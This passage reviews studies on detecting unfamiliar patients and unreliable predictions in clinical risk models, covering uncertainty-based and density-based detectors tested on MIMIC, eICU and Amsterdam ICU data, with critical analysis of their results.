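The network with Bayesian embeddings has 7.2 million parameters, while the ensemble of 200 ordinary networks has 1.2 billion in total. Their prediction AUROCs on MIMIC-III are almost the same. There is much less evidence that the Bayesian network also reproduces the ensemble's uncertainty, only a visual comparison for four patients.

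The embeddings provide some evidence that uncertainty reflects a lack of data. Common words in the clinical notes, such as "the", had the least uncertain embeddings, while rare words, such as "labwork", had some of the most uncertain. But the relationship was loose, and it concerns individual words that occurred in training rather than unfamiliar patients.

### Uncertainty and the risk of death

Dusenberry and colleagues then compared groups of patients in the validation set, which contained 3,089 males and 2,548 females. They divided the adults into four age groups of 1,216 each and put the 773 newborns in a fifth. Uncertainty rose steadily with age and was slightly higher for women than for men, and the death rate followed the same pattern.

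This is partly because disagreement is measured on the probability scale. Suppose two networks' predictions differ by one unit of log-odds for each of two patients. For a patient with a risk of about 5%, they would predict 3% and 8%. For a patient with a risk of about 40%, they would predict 29% and 52%. The gap is almost five times as wide for the second patient, so the standard deviation can rise with risk even when the training data include plenty of similar patients.

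The standard deviation does not depend on risk alone, because it could differ between patients with the same average prediction. But like entropy, it would still tend to flag older and sicker patients. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) repeatedly trained networks on data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments, and similarly found that predictions varied most for high-risk patients.

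Across the 200 networks, those that predicted deaths better among men tended to do worse among women (correlation −0.44). Choosing a network for its overall performance could therefore favor one sex by accident.

Dusenberry and colleagues split each database into training, validation and test sets without excluding any of these groups from training. The higher uncertainty for older patients therefore cannot count as successful OOD detection.

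### An unreliability score for cardiac patients

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, wanted to warn doctors when an individual prediction from a model already in use might be unreliable. They studied the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death within six months of an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Their data came from a registry of patients treated at 94 hospitals in 14 countries, not from routine health records. Of the 43,063 patients, 13,777 had been used to develop the GRACE score, leaving 29,286 for testing.

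The method derives a second risk estimate from the development data and measures how far it differs from the GRACE risk, ŷ. Myers and colleagues fitted one multivariate normal distribution to the features of patients who died and another to those of survivors. They drew at least a million artificial patients from each and calculated the GRACE risk of every one. For any value of ŷ, this gives a ratio β: how common the value is among artificial patients who died, relative to artificial survivors. If π is the overall death rate, Bayes' rule gives the second estimate, and the unreliability score U is its distance from ŷ:

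P = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

U = |P − ŷ|

Suppose the death rate is 7%, the GRACE risk is 30%, and this value is three times as common among artificial patients who died as among those who survived. The second estimate is then 0.21/1.14, or 18%, and U is 0.12. The patient would be in the most unreliable 1%, which began at a U of 0.11. The calculation needs only averages and covariances from the development data, so a hospital could use it without access to other patients' records.

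*Toward Clinically Useful AI*, the researchers' post about the study, reports that for the most unreliable 1% of patients, the GRACE score underestimated the risk of death and was close to random guessing at separating patients who died from survivors. The difference was much smaller between the more unreliable half of patients and the other half. Myers and colleagues also tested the trust score, which compares a patient's distances to training patients with each outcome. Predictions for the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores were about as accurate as those for everyone else.

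A second model, which predicted stroke in hospital, gave weaker results. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients in its data had the outcome. The model again separated patients less well in the most unreliable 1%, but the increase in its average error was not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude in the post that patients with high scores are poorly represented in the data, but the method does not establish this. As Myers and colleagues describe the calculation, U depends on a patient's features only through ŷ, so two patients with the same GRACE risk get the same score even if one has a highly unusual combination of features. This may also explain part of the fall in performance, because GRACE cannot rank the flagged patients well if their GRACE risks are similar.

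High scores were also more common among patients with a high predicted risk, so the score partly tracks risk, as it did with the recurrent networks. According to MIT News' *Technique reveals whether models of patient risk are accurate*, the patients for whom the models worked badly tended to be older and have more cardiac risk factors. Myers and colleagues say that further studies may be needed to tell whether poor performance comes from a faulty model or a different patient population.

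Two models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the patient. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. For one patient in the data used to develop the models, logistic regression estimated a risk of 36%, a neural network 37% and a random forest 3%. The random forest was poorly calibrated, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

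### Disagreement and unfamiliar patients

These studies show that models with similar overall performance can disagree substantially about individual patients. Determining whether they disagree more about unfamiliar patients requires testing them on types of patients absent from the training data.

Changing only the random seed may reveal too little of the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Miller and Blume trained networks on 500 simulated patients and examined predictions for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%. When only the seed changed, the middle 95% of a two-layer network's predictions for a patient spanned 14 percentage points on average. When the training patients changed as well, they spanned 49 points. Logistic regression with a deterministic fitting method gave the same predictions for every seed, so an ensemble of such models differing only in seed would agree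 about any patient, including one unlike anybody in the training data.

Dusenberry and colleagues included newborns in training and found the lowest uncertainty in the youngest group. Ruhe and colleagues withheld newborns from training and found much higher uncertainty for them than for other patients. This difference suggests that uncertainty rises when a patient group is missing from the training data, but the two studies used different networks and features, so it may have other causes. A proper test would train the same model with and without newborns.

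Ulmer and colleagues criticize Dusenberry and colleagues for testing only two types of model and for not evaluating uncertainty on novel patient groups. The five Bayesian networks count as one type because they differ only in which weights have distributions. Measuring disagreement among familiar patients was a legitimate aim, but it doesn't show whether a new disease would produce more disagreement or less. Of the three early studies, only the one by Ruhe and colleagues addressed this question. It used two withheld groups and a single Bayesian method, and Ulmer and colleagues consider its experiments limited too.

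## Experiments that withheld patient groups from training

Two other studies, published in 2020 by researchers at the Amsterdam company Pacmed, withheld more patient groups and compared more methods than Ruhe and colleagues did. Giovanni Cinà worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction in Medical Settings*, predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of 21,139 adult intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, 13.2% of which ended in death. (The paper also circulated under a title ending in "on Medical Tabular Data".) Ulmer and colleagues kept the cohort and the task, added 38,072 stays from eICU with a death rate of 12.5%, and tested more detectors.

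| | Meijerink and colleagues | Ulmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III and eICU |
| Features | 714, from 17 variables | 588, from 14 variables |
| Uncertainty-based detectors | Ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, bootstrapped logistic regression | Single network (with and without temperature scaling), logistic regression, Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop, and ordinary, bootstrapped and anchored ensembles |
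| Uncertainty scores | Entropy | Entropy, maximum class probability, standard deviation, mutual information |
| Density-based detectors | Variational autoencoder | Probabilistic PCA, autoencoder |
| Ensemble members (MIMIC-III) | Two hidden layers of 100 units | One hidden layer of 30 units |
| Extra weight on deaths in training | Yes, in the OOD tests | None described |

Ulmer and colleagues used fewer variables because they kept only those found in both databases. They also tried Gaussian processes, which should in theory respond to distance from the training data, but these did not scale to the full dataset and gave no useful results on smaller samples.

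The variational autoencoder's encoder and decoder had no hidden layers, because adding them made training very unstable. The model was therefore close to a linear method such as PCA. It compressed the data only mildly, from 714 features to 500 numbers.

### Rejecting the most uncertain predictions

Meijerink and colleagues first tested whether uncertainty identifies unreliable predictions among patients like those in the training data. They removed a growing share of the most uncertain test patients and recalculated the prediction AUROC for the rest. With ordinary training, the AUROC fell as they removed more patients. The networks were most certain about survivors, so few of the remaining patients had died, and those few were hard to distinguish from the survivors.

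The result reversed when they used class weighting, which makes errors on patients who died count for more during training. They set the weight to the number of survivors divided by the number of deaths, about 6.6 in this cohort. Prediction AUROC then rose as they removed uncertain patients. It rose more for the ensembles than for single models, but the difference was small when they removed only 20% of patients, the most they think a hospital would accept.

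Class weighting has this effect because it changes which patients have high entropy. If a perfectly trained model would give a patient a risk of p, the same model trained with weight w would give

p_w = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

| Risk without weighting | Entropy | Risk with w = 6.6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 12% | 0.52 bits |
| 13.2% | 0.56 bits | 50% | 1 bit |
| 40% | 0.97 bits | 81% | 0.69 bits |

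With class weighting, entropy is highest for patients whose risk equals the average death rate, and lower for the sickest. Meijerink and colleagues observed that the most certain predictions then include both likely survivors and likely deaths. But entropy still depends only on the predicted risk, so it does not measure how unusual a patient is.

Weighting also makes the predicted risks far too high. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from predicted to observed risk on separate patients, reduced the average gap between predicted and observed death rates to about two percentage points.

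Removing the patients that the variational autoencoder scored as most unusual slightly lowered the prediction model's AUROC. Meijerink and colleagues think some rare patients, such as the extremely ill, are also among the easiest to predict. They therefore recommend ensembles for systems that make yes-or-no classifications and can abstain, and a separate novelty detector for systems where doctors use the predicted risk itself.

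### Corrupted values

Both studies simulated data errors by multiplying one feature across the whole test set. Meijerink and colleagues did this for 30 randomly chosen features, with factors of 10 and 1,000. The variational autoencoder gave the corrupted records higher novelty scores on average, while the ensembles' predictions were more certain for the corrupted records than for the originals.

They argue that this behavior can be reasonable. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, it should predict an extreme risk at 100 °C, even though no patient has such a temperature. They suggest that software could catch abnormal values before they reach the model. Such software would catch an impossible temperature but miss an error that leaves a plausible value.

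Ulmer and colleagues repeated the test with 100 features and factors of up to 10,000. As the error grew, detection AUROC fell to values much worse than guessing for most of the uncertainty-based detectors, whereas a useful detector should improve. This happened on both databases and with every type of uncertainty score. It fits the later proof by Ulmer and Cinà that such scores level off far from the training data.

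Probabilistic PCA and the autoencoder detected larger errors more reliably, as expected. So did two uncertainty-based methods, the anchored ensemble and Bayes by Backprop. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the random anchors push the ensemble's members toward different solutions, so that they disagree about extreme values. The anchored ensemble predicted almost as well as an ordinary ensemble on MIMIC-III, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.847. The result for Bayes by Backprop is less encouraging, because the model had barely learned the clinical task and the researchers attribute its disagreement to underfitting.

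The severity of the test depends on whether the feature is multiplied before or after it is standardized. Before standardization, a heart rate of 85 multiplied by 10 becomes 850. After standardization, an average heart rate is 0 and stays 0. If the standardized feature is normally distributed, a tenfold error would leave about 24% of patients within three standard deviations of the average, and no detector could be expected to find them. Larger factors leave far fewer such patients, so the order of these steps does not explain why detection became worse as the factor grew.

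### Withheld groups

Meijerink and colleagues withheld 13 groups, one at a time, and compared each with test patients from the remaining population. Ulmer and colleagues withheld ten of the same groups from both MIMIC-III and eICU. They also withheld newborns from MIMIC-III. The group sizes and death rates in the table come from Meijerink and colleagues. The figures for how much each group differed and how well a model trained without it predicted death come from Ulmer and colleagues. The prediction AUROCs are for the anchored ensemble.

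| Withheld group | Stays in MIMIC-III | Death rate | Features that differ, MIMIC-III | Features that differ, eICU | Prediction AUROC, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 18,299 | 14.8% | 59% | 62% | 0.71 |
| Elective admissions | 2,840 | 3.4% | 64% | 81% | 0.86 |
| White patients | 15,043 | 12.9% | 33% | 52% | 0.80 |
| Black patients | 2,016 | 9.2% | 51% | 52% | 0.84 |
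| Men | 11,629 | 13.0% | 30% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Women | 9,510 | 13.5% | 31% | 50% | 0.82 |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 4,275 | 21.7% | 57% | 75% | 0.77 |
| Hypertension with complications | 2,274 | 15.1% | 51% | 39% | 0.80 |
| Thyroid disorders | 1,729 | 13.5% | 39% | 39% | 0.81 |
| Epilepsy or convulsions | 965 | 15.3% | 40% | 60% | 0.82 |
| Newborns | | | 70% | | 0.47 |

The three groups that only Meijerink and colleagues withheld were small: 679 stays of Hispanic patients, 492 of Asian patients and 319 of patients with pancreatic disorders other than diabetes.

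In experiments by Meijerink and colleagues, the ensembles gave most withheld groups about the same uncertainty as ordinary test patients, so detection AUROC was close to 0.5. The clearest exception was emergency admissions, which received higher uncertainty. Elective admissions received lower uncertainty than patients from the groups used in training. The variational autoencoder scored above 0.5 for every group, but they take this only as a sign that the groups differ at least slightly from the training data.

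Ulmer and colleagues could reliably detect only newborns. All the detectors, including the autoencoder and probabilistic PCA, failed on every other group in both databases. The density-based detectors avoided the worst failures, such as the very low detection AUROCs that the uncertainty-based ones had for elective admissions. Ulmer and colleagues describe their results as partly disagreeing with earlier findings, but for density models the disagreement may be mostly one of emphasis. For example, a detection AUROC of 0.55 could be described either as above chance or as of little use on a ward.

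The success with newborns has limited practical value. The cohort included only adults by design, and a hospital could keep newborns away from an adult model by checking their age. Flagging them would at least have been justified, because all the models except Bayes by Backprop had a prediction AUROC between 0.34 and 0.47 for newborns, meaning they tended to give higher risks to those who survived than to those who died.

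There was less need for a warning with most other groups, since the anchored ensemble predicted death among women, men, Black patients and patients with epilepsy almost as well as in its ordinary test. It did worse for patients with renal failure, but perhaps not because they were absent from training. Patients who all have a serious illness can be hard to rank by risk even for a model trained on many of them. Neither study compares the model with one trained on data that includes the withheld group, which would be needed to measure the effect of leaving that group out.

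### The disagreement over emergency admissions

Both studies found that models trained without emergency admissions predicted death poorly for them. They disagree on whether the models' uncertainty gave any warning.

Meijerink and colleagues report relatively high uncertainty and relatively poor predictions for emergency admissions, and low uncertainty and good predictions for elective admissions. They saw this link between uncertainty and poor predictions in most groups. They argue that it may matter more than detecting unfamiliar patients as such, because overconfidence does no harm where a model generalizes well.

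Ulmer and colleagues draw a warning from the same group, emergency patients. Their detectors recognized these patients barely as well as guessing would, and most models had a prediction AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74. The researchers describe a hospital where such a model confidently makes poor predictions and staff notice only after treating several of these patients.

The two results may differ only slightly. Meijerink and colleagues call emergencies the most clearly detected group, but they conclude that the ensembles did not detect the withheld groups effectively.

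The pattern that Meijerink and colleagues found could also arise without the model recognizing unfamiliar patients. A network trained with class weighting on emergencies alone has its highest entropy, 1 bit, for a patient with the average emergency risk of death, 14.8%, and an entropy of about 0.61 bits for a patient with a 3% risk. Elective patients rarely die, so their entropy should be low whether or not the network has seen any. The evidence for a general link between uncertainty and poor prediction also depends heavily on emergency and elective admissions, since most other groups had detection AUROCs close to 0.5.

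Class weighting could also have caused the two studies' results to differ. Of the 2,840 elective stays, 3.4% ended in death, so a network trained on them would use a weight of about 28 for deaths. In theory, predictions for patients with risks of 1%, 5% and 20% would then have entropies of 0.77, 0.97 and 0.54 bits, compared with 0.08, 0.29 and 0.72 without weighting. Weighting therefore makes entropy better at flagging emergencies with a moderately raised risk but worse at flagging those with a high risk. The net effect depends on the predictions for the 18,299 emergencies, so these calculations alone cannot explain why the study that used weighting had the better result.

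The studies also differed in network size, amount of dropout and number of variables, so their published results cannot isolate a cause. One could run both sets of networks with and without weighting, then compare the networks' uncertainty for emergency and elective patients with the same predicted risk. If uncertainty were still higher for emergency patients, that would be evidence that the networks had detected something other than risk.

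The shortage of training data complicates both interpretations. The 2,840 elective stays include only about 97 deaths. Training on 70% of them would give the network roughly 2,000 stays and 68 deaths, compared with about 14,700 stays and 1,900 deaths in the full training set. With 588 or 714 features, a model trained on so few deaths would probably perform poorly on any group of patients. The ensemble members' predictions might also vary widely for elective patients, which would make emergencies harder to distinguish by their uncertainty. A control model trained on an equally small sample of mixed admissions would show how much of the poor performance comes from the missing emergencies.

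### Whether a withheld group is really unfamiliar

A detector may fail to flag withheld patients because it works poorly, or because their records resemble those of the training patients, as many men's records may resemble women's.

Overlap limits every detector, however good. Let T be the largest gap that any rule could achieve between the share of OOD patients it flags and the share of in-distribution patients it flags. T is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Then

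detection AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − T)² / 2

If the distributions overlap by 80%, T is 0.2 and no detector can exceed 0.68, even one designed with full knowledge of the withheld group. If they overlap by 10%, the limit is 0.995. Readers therefore need an estimate of the overlap to interpret a result near 0.5.

Ulmer and colleagues checked that the withheld groups were distinct enough from the other patients by counting the features whose averages differed. They used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, with a cutoff of p < 0.01. If the groups did not differ, about 1% of features would meet this cutoff by chance. In MIMIC-III, the share ranged from 30% for men to 70% for newborns, so the withheld groups did differ from the rest.

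However, the test shows only that averages differ, and in a large dataset even tiny differences are statistically significant. For men and women in MIMIC-III, a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough. With a gap that small in one normally distributed feature, the best detector using that feature would reach an AUROC of 0.51. The share of features that differ significantly between the sexes also depends on sample size. It rises from about 30% in MIMIC-III to 50% in eICU, probably in part because eICU has nearly twice as many stays.

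The features are also far from independent. Each variable contributes 42 features, so the three blood pressure variables account for 126, or 21% of the total. A single physiological difference could therefore make a large share of the features differ. But the test would miss a group with ordinary averages and unusual combinations of values, so a low percentage does not prove that the group resembles the training data.

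The percentage of features that differ is a poor predictor of whether detectors will find a group. Elective admissions in eICU differed in 81% of features, more than the newborns in MIMIC-III, yet the detectors did not find them reliably. Ulmer and colleagues plotted the patients in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar records close together, and the elective admissions were scattered among the others. The researchers suggest that it matters which features differ, as well as how many.

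The plot supports the idea that these patients overlap with the training data, but it cannot measure the overlap. t-SNE is designed to preserve each patient's nearest neighbors while reducing 588 dimensions to two, and it distorts larger distances, so groups that mix in the plot may still be separable in the full data. A more direct check, which Ulmer and colleagues do not report, would be to train a classifier on labeled examples of both groups and test it on new patients. An OOD detector's failure would be unsurprising if even this classifier did no better than chance, but if the classifier separated the groups well, the detector would have missed information in the record.

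The choice of variables probably increased the overlap. The 14 variables cover blood pressure, heart rate, breathing, oxygen, temperature, glucose, blood pH and consciousness. They do not include thyroid hormones, or the creatinine and urine output that doctors use to diagnose acute kidney failure. The detectors could therefore recognize thyroid disease and acute kidney failure only through their effects on other measurements.

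The diagnosis groups are also imperfect substitutes for a new disease. They come from codes assigned at the end of the hospital stay, which can include long-standing conditions unrelated to the reason for intensive care. Many patients with a thyroid disorder may have been admitted for pneumonia or heart surgery, and the training data would still contain other patients admitted for the same reasons. A new disease could produce combinations of values that no training patient had.

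These objections weaken the claim that the detectors failed on every withheld group, but they do not show that the detectors work. Some groups within a hospital are easier to detect than others. In a later benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that detection stayed near chance when they split patients by age, but reached about 0.80 when all the training patients came from a cardiovascular intensive care unit and the OOD patients came from other units.

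### Another database as the OOD group

In their remaining test, Ulmer and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III and treated all eICU patients as OOD, then swapped the two databases. Overlap was much less of a problem in this test because the databases formed almost completely separate clusters in a t-SNE plot.

The density-based detectors did best whether the training data came from MIMIC-III or eICU. Among the uncertainty-based detectors trained on MIMIC-III, Bayes by Backprop and the anchored ensemble did comparatively well, and the bootstrapped ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout improved slightly. None of these improvements appeared with training on eICU. The researchers conclude that the successes depended on peculiarities of the training data and the weights the networks had learned. These results are stronger evidence against uncertainty scores than the results for men and women, because the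 density-based detectors' success here shows that the records contained enough information to tell the groups apart.

However, detecting that patients came from the other database would not have identified bad predictions. When the ordinary network was trained on one database and tested on the other, its prediction AUROC was 0.87 in both directions, compared with 0.847 when it was trained and tested on MIMIC-III and 0.842 when it was trained and tested on eICU. A detector that flagged every patient from the other database would therefore have marked as unreliable a set of predictions that ranked patients well.

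Some of the separation may also come from how the hospitals recorded their data. For eICU, the researchers used invasive blood pressure, which staff measure through an arterial catheter, while the corresponding MIMIC-III variables are labeled only as blood pressure. Patients without a catheter would have no invasive readings, and the researchers filled missing values with averages. A density-based detector could pick up this difference even if the patients were equally ill.

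## Comparisons of density models and other dedicated detectors

In the tests by Ulmer and colleagues, density-based detectors distinguished between patients from two databases more reliably than uncertainty scores did. A hospital would still have to choose a density model, and two later studies compared several, along with detectors from image research. Giovanni Cinà worked on both studies and on the earlier experiments, so none of them are fully independent of one another.

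### Six detectors in one Amsterdam hospital

Zadorozhny and colleagues left out ordinary uncertainty-based detectors because they had performed poorly on tabular medical data. They compared a normalizing flow, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, probabilistic PCA, the local outlier factor and Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE). The local outlier factor compares the density of training patients around a new patient with the density around that patient's five nearest neighbors. DUE passes the features through a neural network designed to preserve distances, then through a Gaussian process, and uses the standard deviation as the novelty score.

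The detectors were meant to protect a model that predicts death or readmission after a patient leaves intensive care, so most of the OOD groups consist of patients for whom nobody should use the model yet.

| OOD group | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients several days from discharge | Varies by day | Detection improved with distance from discharge for all detectors except DUE; the flow was almost perfect at 4–5 days |
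| On a ventilator | 15,374 | Most detectors gave higher scores; the flow separated the groups best |
| On continuous blood filtration for kidney failure | 1,610 | As for ventilation |
| Receiving norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure | 774 | Flow 0.97–0.98 at best across the two drug groups |
| Receiving enoximone, which strengthens the heartbeat | 57 | As for norepinephrine |
| Confirmed COVID-19 | 130 | Flow above 0.90; autoencoder, variational autoencoder and probabilistic PCA above 0.70 |
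| Suspected COVID-19 | 140 | Flow above 0.90 |

The paper calls all of these records patients, but the 15,374 on ventilators are probably patient-days, since the whole database covers only 15,753 patients.

These results are much better than any detector achieved on the withheld groups in MIMIC-III, apart from newborns. One reason is that these groups are easier to detect. Patients about to leave intensive care are fairly stable, whereas those on ventilators or norepinephrine are seriously ill, so their measurements should differ in many ways. Some features are also strong clues to which treatment a patient is receiving. For ventilation, these include tidal volume, the amount of air moved per breath, which ventilators measure routinely. For blood filtration, they include creatinine, urea and urine output.

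The COVID-19 result is the most interesting because the disease really was new, but the result is hard to interpret. The COVID-19 records came from the same intensive care unit, but through a separate data collection, the Dutch Data Warehouse. A detector could have responded to the disease, to differences in how the two collections processed measurements, or to changes in care over the years. The flow also scored above 0.90 for suspected cases, which is consistent with any of these explanations, since many of those patients may have had similar lung disease. Patients without COVID-19 from the same months and the same data collection would have been a useful control group.

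The flow did badly in one case, when it had to detect patients who had died and undergone an autopsy. This was part of a test that grouped patients by where they went after intensive care. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest that the type of data was the cause, because this test used 150 features, 84 of them categorical, and flows suit continuous data. But the autopsy group contained only four patients, too few to establish that the flow had a problem at all. The appendix is also inconsistent about which test used the 150 features. According to one passage, it was the drug test. If so, the flow reached 0.97 with more categorical features than continuous ones.

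### Explaining a flag, and how long it takes

A doctor who sees a flag will want to know what is unusual about the patient. With an autoencoder, one can see which features it reconstructed worst. For the other detectors, Zadorozhny and colleagues propose SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that divides a model's output among the input features according to how much each contributed.

The paper describes two ways to check SHAP's explanations of novelty scores. In the first, researchers split patients by one feature, such as heart rate, and train the detector on one group. They then score the other group and check whether SHAP ranks that feature highly. In the second, clinicians look at the test patients with the highest novelty scores and judge whether the features SHAP ranks highest have clinically unusual values. Correlated features complicate both checks because SHAP can divide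 importance among them. For example, if systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure are all low, SHAP may not rank any of them highly. The paper reports how long the calculations took but gives no results from either check, so it remains unclear whether the explanations would make sense to a doctor.

| Detector | Seconds to score one patient | Seconds to explain the score with SHAP |
|---|---|---|
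| Autoencoder | 0.0006 | 1.8 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.0016 | 1.8 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.0041 | 68.1 |
| DUE | 0.029 | 45.7 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.078 | 24.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.137 | 34.2 |

All six are fast enough to score patients as they arrive. The explanations take longer. The 24 seconds the flow needs to produce one would hardly matter for a discharge decision, but would matter more for a model that updates its prediction every few minutes for every patient on a ward.

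### A benchmark of 24 detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared seven density-based and 17 post-hoc detectors on eICU and MIMIC-IV. The density-based detectors were the six from Amsterdam and HI-VAE, a variational autoencoder for data that mix numbers and categories. They applied each post-hoc detector to three mortality models: a plain neural network; a ResNet, which has connections that skip layers; and a transformer. They published a journal version in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025, but the table gives selected detection AUROCs from the 2023 preprint.

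| Detector | Trained on MIMIC-IV, eICU as OOD | Trained on eICU, MIMIC-IV as OOD | First care unit, MIMIC-IV | Age, MIMIC-IV | Age, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.794 | 0.568 | 0.500 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.958 | 0.797 | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Probabilistic PCA | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.513 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.318 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
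| Maximum class probability, plain network | 0.134 | 0.512 | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.463 |
| Maximum class probability, transformer | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.534 | 0.481 |
| Mahalanobis distance, plain network | 0.989 | 0.843 | 0.680 | 0.538 | 0.517 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.740 | 0.554 | 0.516 |
| Mahalanobis distance, transformer | 0.942 | 0.841 | 0.778 | 0.501 | 0.508 |

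In the third column of results, the training patients all came from a cardiovascular intensive care unit and the OOD patients came from other units. In the age tests, patients over 70 were in-distribution and younger patients were OOD.

The AUROC of 0.134 means that when a plain network trained on MIMIC-IV was given one patient from MIMIC-IV and one from eICU, it was more confident about the eICU patient in about 87% of pairs. Reversing the score would give a detection AUROC of 0.866, but one would first have to know that the score was backwards. In the test on care units, the same score had an AUROC of 0.660, and reversing it would have reduced that to 0.340, which is worse than guessing.

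A difference in mortality risk may explain part of this. In the benchmark's cohorts, 12.6% of MIMIC-IV patients died, compared with 6.8% of eICU patients, so a good model should be more confident on average that an eICU patient will survive. That difference alone seems too small to explain 0.134. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence far from the training data, and suggest that models trained on eICU are less prone to this because its data come from many hospitals.

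Mahalanobis distance worked much better on the same networks. Other detectors that use distance in the hidden layer also tended to outperform those based on the output, so the trained model contained information about unfamiliar patients that did not show in its predicted risk. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude from this that post-hoc detectors can compete with density models, which earlier researchers had doubted.

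The model that predicted best wasn't always the best basis for a detector. The transformer predicted death best in both databases, with an AUROC of 0.891 in eICU and 0.801 in MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.879 and 0.773 for the ResNet. But Mahalanobis distance detected patients from the other database more reliably when applied to the ResNet.

Seven of the 17 post-hoc detectors are variations on the same signal, the network's confidence. This is probably why all seven scored between 0.13 and 0.15 on eICU patients when applied to the plain network trained on MIMIC-IV. None of the 17 uses an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian network. The benchmark therefore adds evidence against using a single model's confidence to detect unfamiliar patients, but it does not test whether disagreement between models can detect them.

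### How far the benchmark supports its conclusion

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detecting far-OOD patients is almost a solved problem, while detecting near-OOD patients remains open. In the summary of the doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) similarly concludes that current methods find obvious cases but struggle with subtle ones.

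The first half of the conclusion depends on which differences the detectors picked up. When trained on eICU, the flow separated the two databases perfectly. Both contain adults who spent at least two days in American intensive care units, so their illnesses alone are unlikely to explain this result. As in the earlier swap between eICU and MIMIC-III, differences in equipment and charting habits could account for much of the separation. Detecting those differences would still be useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its data resemble the training data, but less so to one looking for unusual patients among its own.

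A detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than most wards would tolerate. The autoencoder trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.965 for detecting MIMIC-IV patients, but at the threshold that caught 95% of them, it also flagged 17.5% of eICU patients. In the test on care units, the variational autoencoder had the highest average AUROC of any detector but flagged 72% of in-distribution patients at the same sensitivity.

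The near-OOD results for age and sex are close to chance, and overlap between the groups may be the main reason. In MIMIC-IV, detectors did somewhat better when they were trained on patients admitted on the day of their surgery and tested on other admission types, with AUROCs up to about 0.63. In eICU, the best AUROC for ethnicity was 0.611, from the flow trained on Caucasian patients.

The age test is hard to interpret because the paper lists age among the clinical variables for both databases but does not state whether the researchers removed it when they split the patients by age. If they removed it, the detectors had to infer age from vital signs and laboratory values, and a result near 0.5 is unsurprising. If they kept it, the detectors failed to separate groups that a simple rule based on age would have separated perfectly.

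Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that overlap does not explain every failure. They multiplied a single eICU feature by 10 and regard the resulting records as clearly different from the originals. This is fair for most measurements, although a value of zero would not change. Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.744 on the ResNet and 0.599 on the transformer in this test, and the best density-based detector, the local outlier factor, scored 0.844.

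### Why the flow went from first to last

The normalizing flow was the best detector in Amsterdam. In the benchmark, it was also the best at detecting MIMIC-IV patients when trained on eICU, but it had the lowest score of any detector, 0.318, in the test on care units. In that test it was trained on cardiovascular patients, yet it rated patients from other units as more typical in about two thirds of pairs. It also did worse than chance when trained on same-day surgical admissions, scoring 0.440. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't explain these reversals.

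One possibility is that the OOD patients were more extreme than the training patients in one test and less extreme in the other. In Amsterdam, the OOD patients were mostly sicker than the training patients, so they should lie further out, where density is low. Many cardiovascular patients have just had heart surgery, and their measurements may vary more than those of patients elsewhere. Patients from the other units could then lie in the middle of the training distribution and receive high densities, just as an image model gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. But if that were the whole explanation, probabilistic PCA should also have failed, since it estimates a density too, and it scored 0.751 on the same patients.

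A more likely explanation is that the flow estimated the density badly. The Amsterdam data had 56 features, most of them a single daily summary of one measurement. MIMIC-IV had nine measurements over time, each summarized in 42 ways, which makes 378 features before adding age and the other variables. Many of these features are nearly redundant. For instance, the numbers of measurements in the first and second halves of a stay should roughly add up to the total. The flow also had less training data, since the cardiovascular patients were only part of a cohort of 18,180, while the Amsterdam data contained 40,923 eligible records.

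Sixty-three of those 378 features are counts. A flow treats its inputs as continuous, so it can raise the density of its training patients by placing narrow peaks at common whole numbers. A new patient whose counts match the peaks may then look very typical, even if their blood pressure is unusual. Categorical features cause the same problem. An autoencoder uses reconstruction error instead of density, so its training does not reward such peaks, and it did well in this test. Retraining the flow on the same cardiovascular patients with one summary per measurement would show how much of the failure comes from the features.

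Published rankings warrant caution, because a hospital that chose the top-ranked detector from Amsterdam and trained it on a cardiovascular unit could have ended up with one that performed worse than chance. The autoencoder and probabilistic PCA seem safer because they never failed as badly in the benchmark, but that evidence comes from the same few databases. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend that each hospital build test groups from its own records, but do not say how to combine the results. For a safety check, the worst result on a relevant group seems more informative than the average, which can hide a score as low as 0.318.

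### Patients the benchmark removed

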